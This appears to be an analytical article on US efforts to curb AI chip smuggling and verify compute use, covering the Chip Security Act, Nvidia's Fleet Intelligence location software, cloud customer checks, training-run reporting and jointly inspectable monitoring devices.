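Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged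 a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

The committee's version allows more options than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism that is "feasible and appropriate" at the time, which could be signal-delay checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site or statements from the company. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, reasonably argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

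In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) gives Foster some independent support, reporting that developers have already demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s. Such demonstrations are still far from a system that works for millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

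The bill's prospects improved in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed it and related chip bills for the first time. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the text takes language from the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and another chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December.

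### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Acting ahead of Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it combines server data with signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

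Nvidia's announcement gave no start date for the requirement and did not specify whether it covers all chips already installed, as 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out. The article also notes that the software is neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote off switch. The chips the software covers so far would fill less than a fifth of Colossus 2.

Fleet Intelligence will probably work better on careless customers than on smugglers, who have no reason to install it. Its main value may be that Nvidia would now notice if a legitimate cloud company lost a thousand chips. Nvidia also plans to make more visits to customers' sites and appoint a new compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

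The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to political pressure. Three days later Huang, its chief executive, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). CSET prefers an independent operator because a company that profits from every sale is not the ideal judge of its customers.

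### Identity checks by cloud operators

A cloud operator can check who is using the chips, which location software can't do. The operator asks each new customer for its legal name, owners and ultimate parent company, verifies the answers against company registers and payment details, and compares the names with lists of restricted buyers. It then tracks the customer's total use and, if that reaches a legal limit, asks for a licence or ends the service.

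Richardson and colleagues take up a 2024 proposal by Heim and others in which data-centre operators keep records of compute use, verify what AI companies say about it and enforce the rules. Operators can act on chips that arrived years ago, whereas export controls mainly affect future shipments. They can also end a service within minutes, while investigators may need months to find a smuggled server. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies operate about half of the data-centre capacity outside the United States, so Washington could apply such checks widely without selling or withholding chips.

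A developer could evade these checks by renting through shell companies. If it used ten, each might stay below the limit, and the operator would notice only if it looked into who owned them, as BIS's November 2026 rule requires. The checks also depend on the operator being a separate company from the user, because a developer or ministry that runs its own data centre would be checking itself.

Customer checks can also expose operators to conflicting legal demands from two governments. If the US government asked an American company in France for a list of its French customers, the company might break European privacy law by providing it. The host government could reduce the conflict by requesting the same records under its own law, and the two countries' regulators could then compare findings.

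### Reports on large training runs

A regulator that knows who the customer is may still not know what the customer is training. To report a training run, the developer or cloud operator estimates the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed each chip achieves in practice. If the total is likely to exceed a threshold, the company tells the regulator, ideally before the run starts. The regulator can then ask for the developer's safety framework and test results, and compare the report with other records. For example, a developer that declared 8 × 10²⁵ operations would have to explain the difference if its cloud bills showed 100,000 H100s training for 35 days, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

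Someone has to add up the computing a developer uses across cloud companies. If a developer divides a training run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five companies, each sees only 2 × 10²⁵ and has nothing to report under a threshold of 10²⁶. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, but possible.

Operators may also struggle to tell training from inference. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data constantly, while inference rises and falls with customers' demand. But developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which involves a great deal of inference. Asking the developer and checking a sample of its logs would probably work better than guessing from network traffic.

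A duty of this kind is already in force in the EU, where the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations. The United States has created similar duties twice and dropped both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule's duty for cloud companies was dropped with the rest of that rule.

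### Using a chokepoint and keeping it

All these checks are easiest to impose while nearly everyone buys from the same few suppliers. Nvidia can add a location check to most of the world's AI chips through its own software. If there were ten comparable chip designers in six countries, each government would have to persuade or compel its own companies, and a buyer who disliked the checks could buy from another supplier.

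But the checks themselves would give foreign governments a reason to buy chips elsewhere. Location software would strengthen Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and these governments would have to trust that the software reports only a chip's location and that nobody can later add an off switch.

China has already objected to the possibility of tracking and remote shutdown functions in American chips. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claims by American experts that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The Chip Security Act was then less than three months old. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. Two weeks later, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments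 Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments. The devices were not built into the chips, but the report made Chinese suspicions easier to believe.

The complaint also suited Beijing's drive to replace American technology. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that even permission to buy the H200 did not seem to slow that drive. If China will build its own chips whatever Washington does, tracking does little harm to US interests there. It would do more harm in countries such as Malaysia or the UAE, which have so far been willing to build on American hardware. Huawei can't yet supply them in quantity, so they will probably accept tracking for now and look for alternatives later.

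Supporters of the bill think location checks would keep those customers. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and easier sales, which help smugglers. It argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where chips were, and that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a good argument for a buyer such as a Malaysian ministry that does not plan to resell its chips, but it depends on BIS relaxing the licences in return. A company's promise to hold the data is also limited reassurance if an American court or agency can demand it.

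A rival chip supplier with a small market share could still undermine rules on frontier models by filling one very large data centre. The 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install would equal about 81,000 H100s on paper. If they ran as efficiently, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, and checks built into American chips would not detect it. Location checks could still catch smugglers for years after they could no longer find every large training run.

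### Verification hardware that both sides could inspect

Beijing might accept a check that its own engineers had helped to design. Such a check would be very hard to build into an AI chip, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and proprietary software, and no inspector could rule out a hidden function. A separate device could be much simpler. It could sit on the cables between servers and use older parts that both countries know how to make and examine.

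Such a device would record a short digital fingerprint of the data passing between the servers, while the developer kept the full data. Inspectors would later pick moments at random, and the developer would rerun the calculations from those moments on a small cluster that both sides trusted. The results would have to match the fingerprints. A secret training run would leave traffic that the developer couldn't explain. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a related method in which the chips themselves occasionally save a snapshot of the model and the developer has to show which training run produced it.

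Each side would also want to know that nobody had tampered with the devices. Inspectors could choose some at random and take them apart. If 5% had been altered, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Nuclear disarmament offers a partial precedent. From 2007 Britain and Norway developed a prototype that measured radiation from an object and showed only a green or red light, so that an inspector could confirm what the object was without learning how a warhead works. A device for checking AI systems would also have to limit what it reveals, because developers won't let a rival's inspectors read their model weights. The checking would be harder, though, because a training run involves far more data than one radiation measurement, and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

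Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole system. They acknowledge that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers. The methods that already work mostly serve export controls:

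| Method | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trackers hidden in shipments | American authorities reportedly used them in 2025 |
| Signal-delay checks | Demonstrated on H100s, and part of Fleet Intelligence |
| Compulsory checks on exported chips | In the negotiated US defence bill, not yet law |
| Customer checks for rented compute | Required under the November 2026 rule |
| Reports on large training runs | Required in the EU, dropped by the US government |
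| Chips that save evidence of training | Proposal |
| Jointly designed monitoring devices | Proposal |

Joint devices monitor only the data centres that a government declares. To find undeclared ones, inspectors would still need to know how many chips existed and where they had gone. Nvidia and TSMC could supply most of this information for American designs, but only Beijing could supply it for Huawei's. Unlike a check that Washington imposes through Nvidia, however, a joint system could outlast Nvidia's dominance, because China would have agreed to it.

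Over the next few years, while Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, the United States could offer better access to those who accept an openly inspectable device, and apply the same device to its own developers. Chinese engineers would learn something about American security, and American companies would have to admit inspectors to their data centres, which none has agreed to do. Waiting until Huawei can supply enough chips for large clusters by itself would spare both sides these difficulties for now, but would leave Washington with much less to offer.
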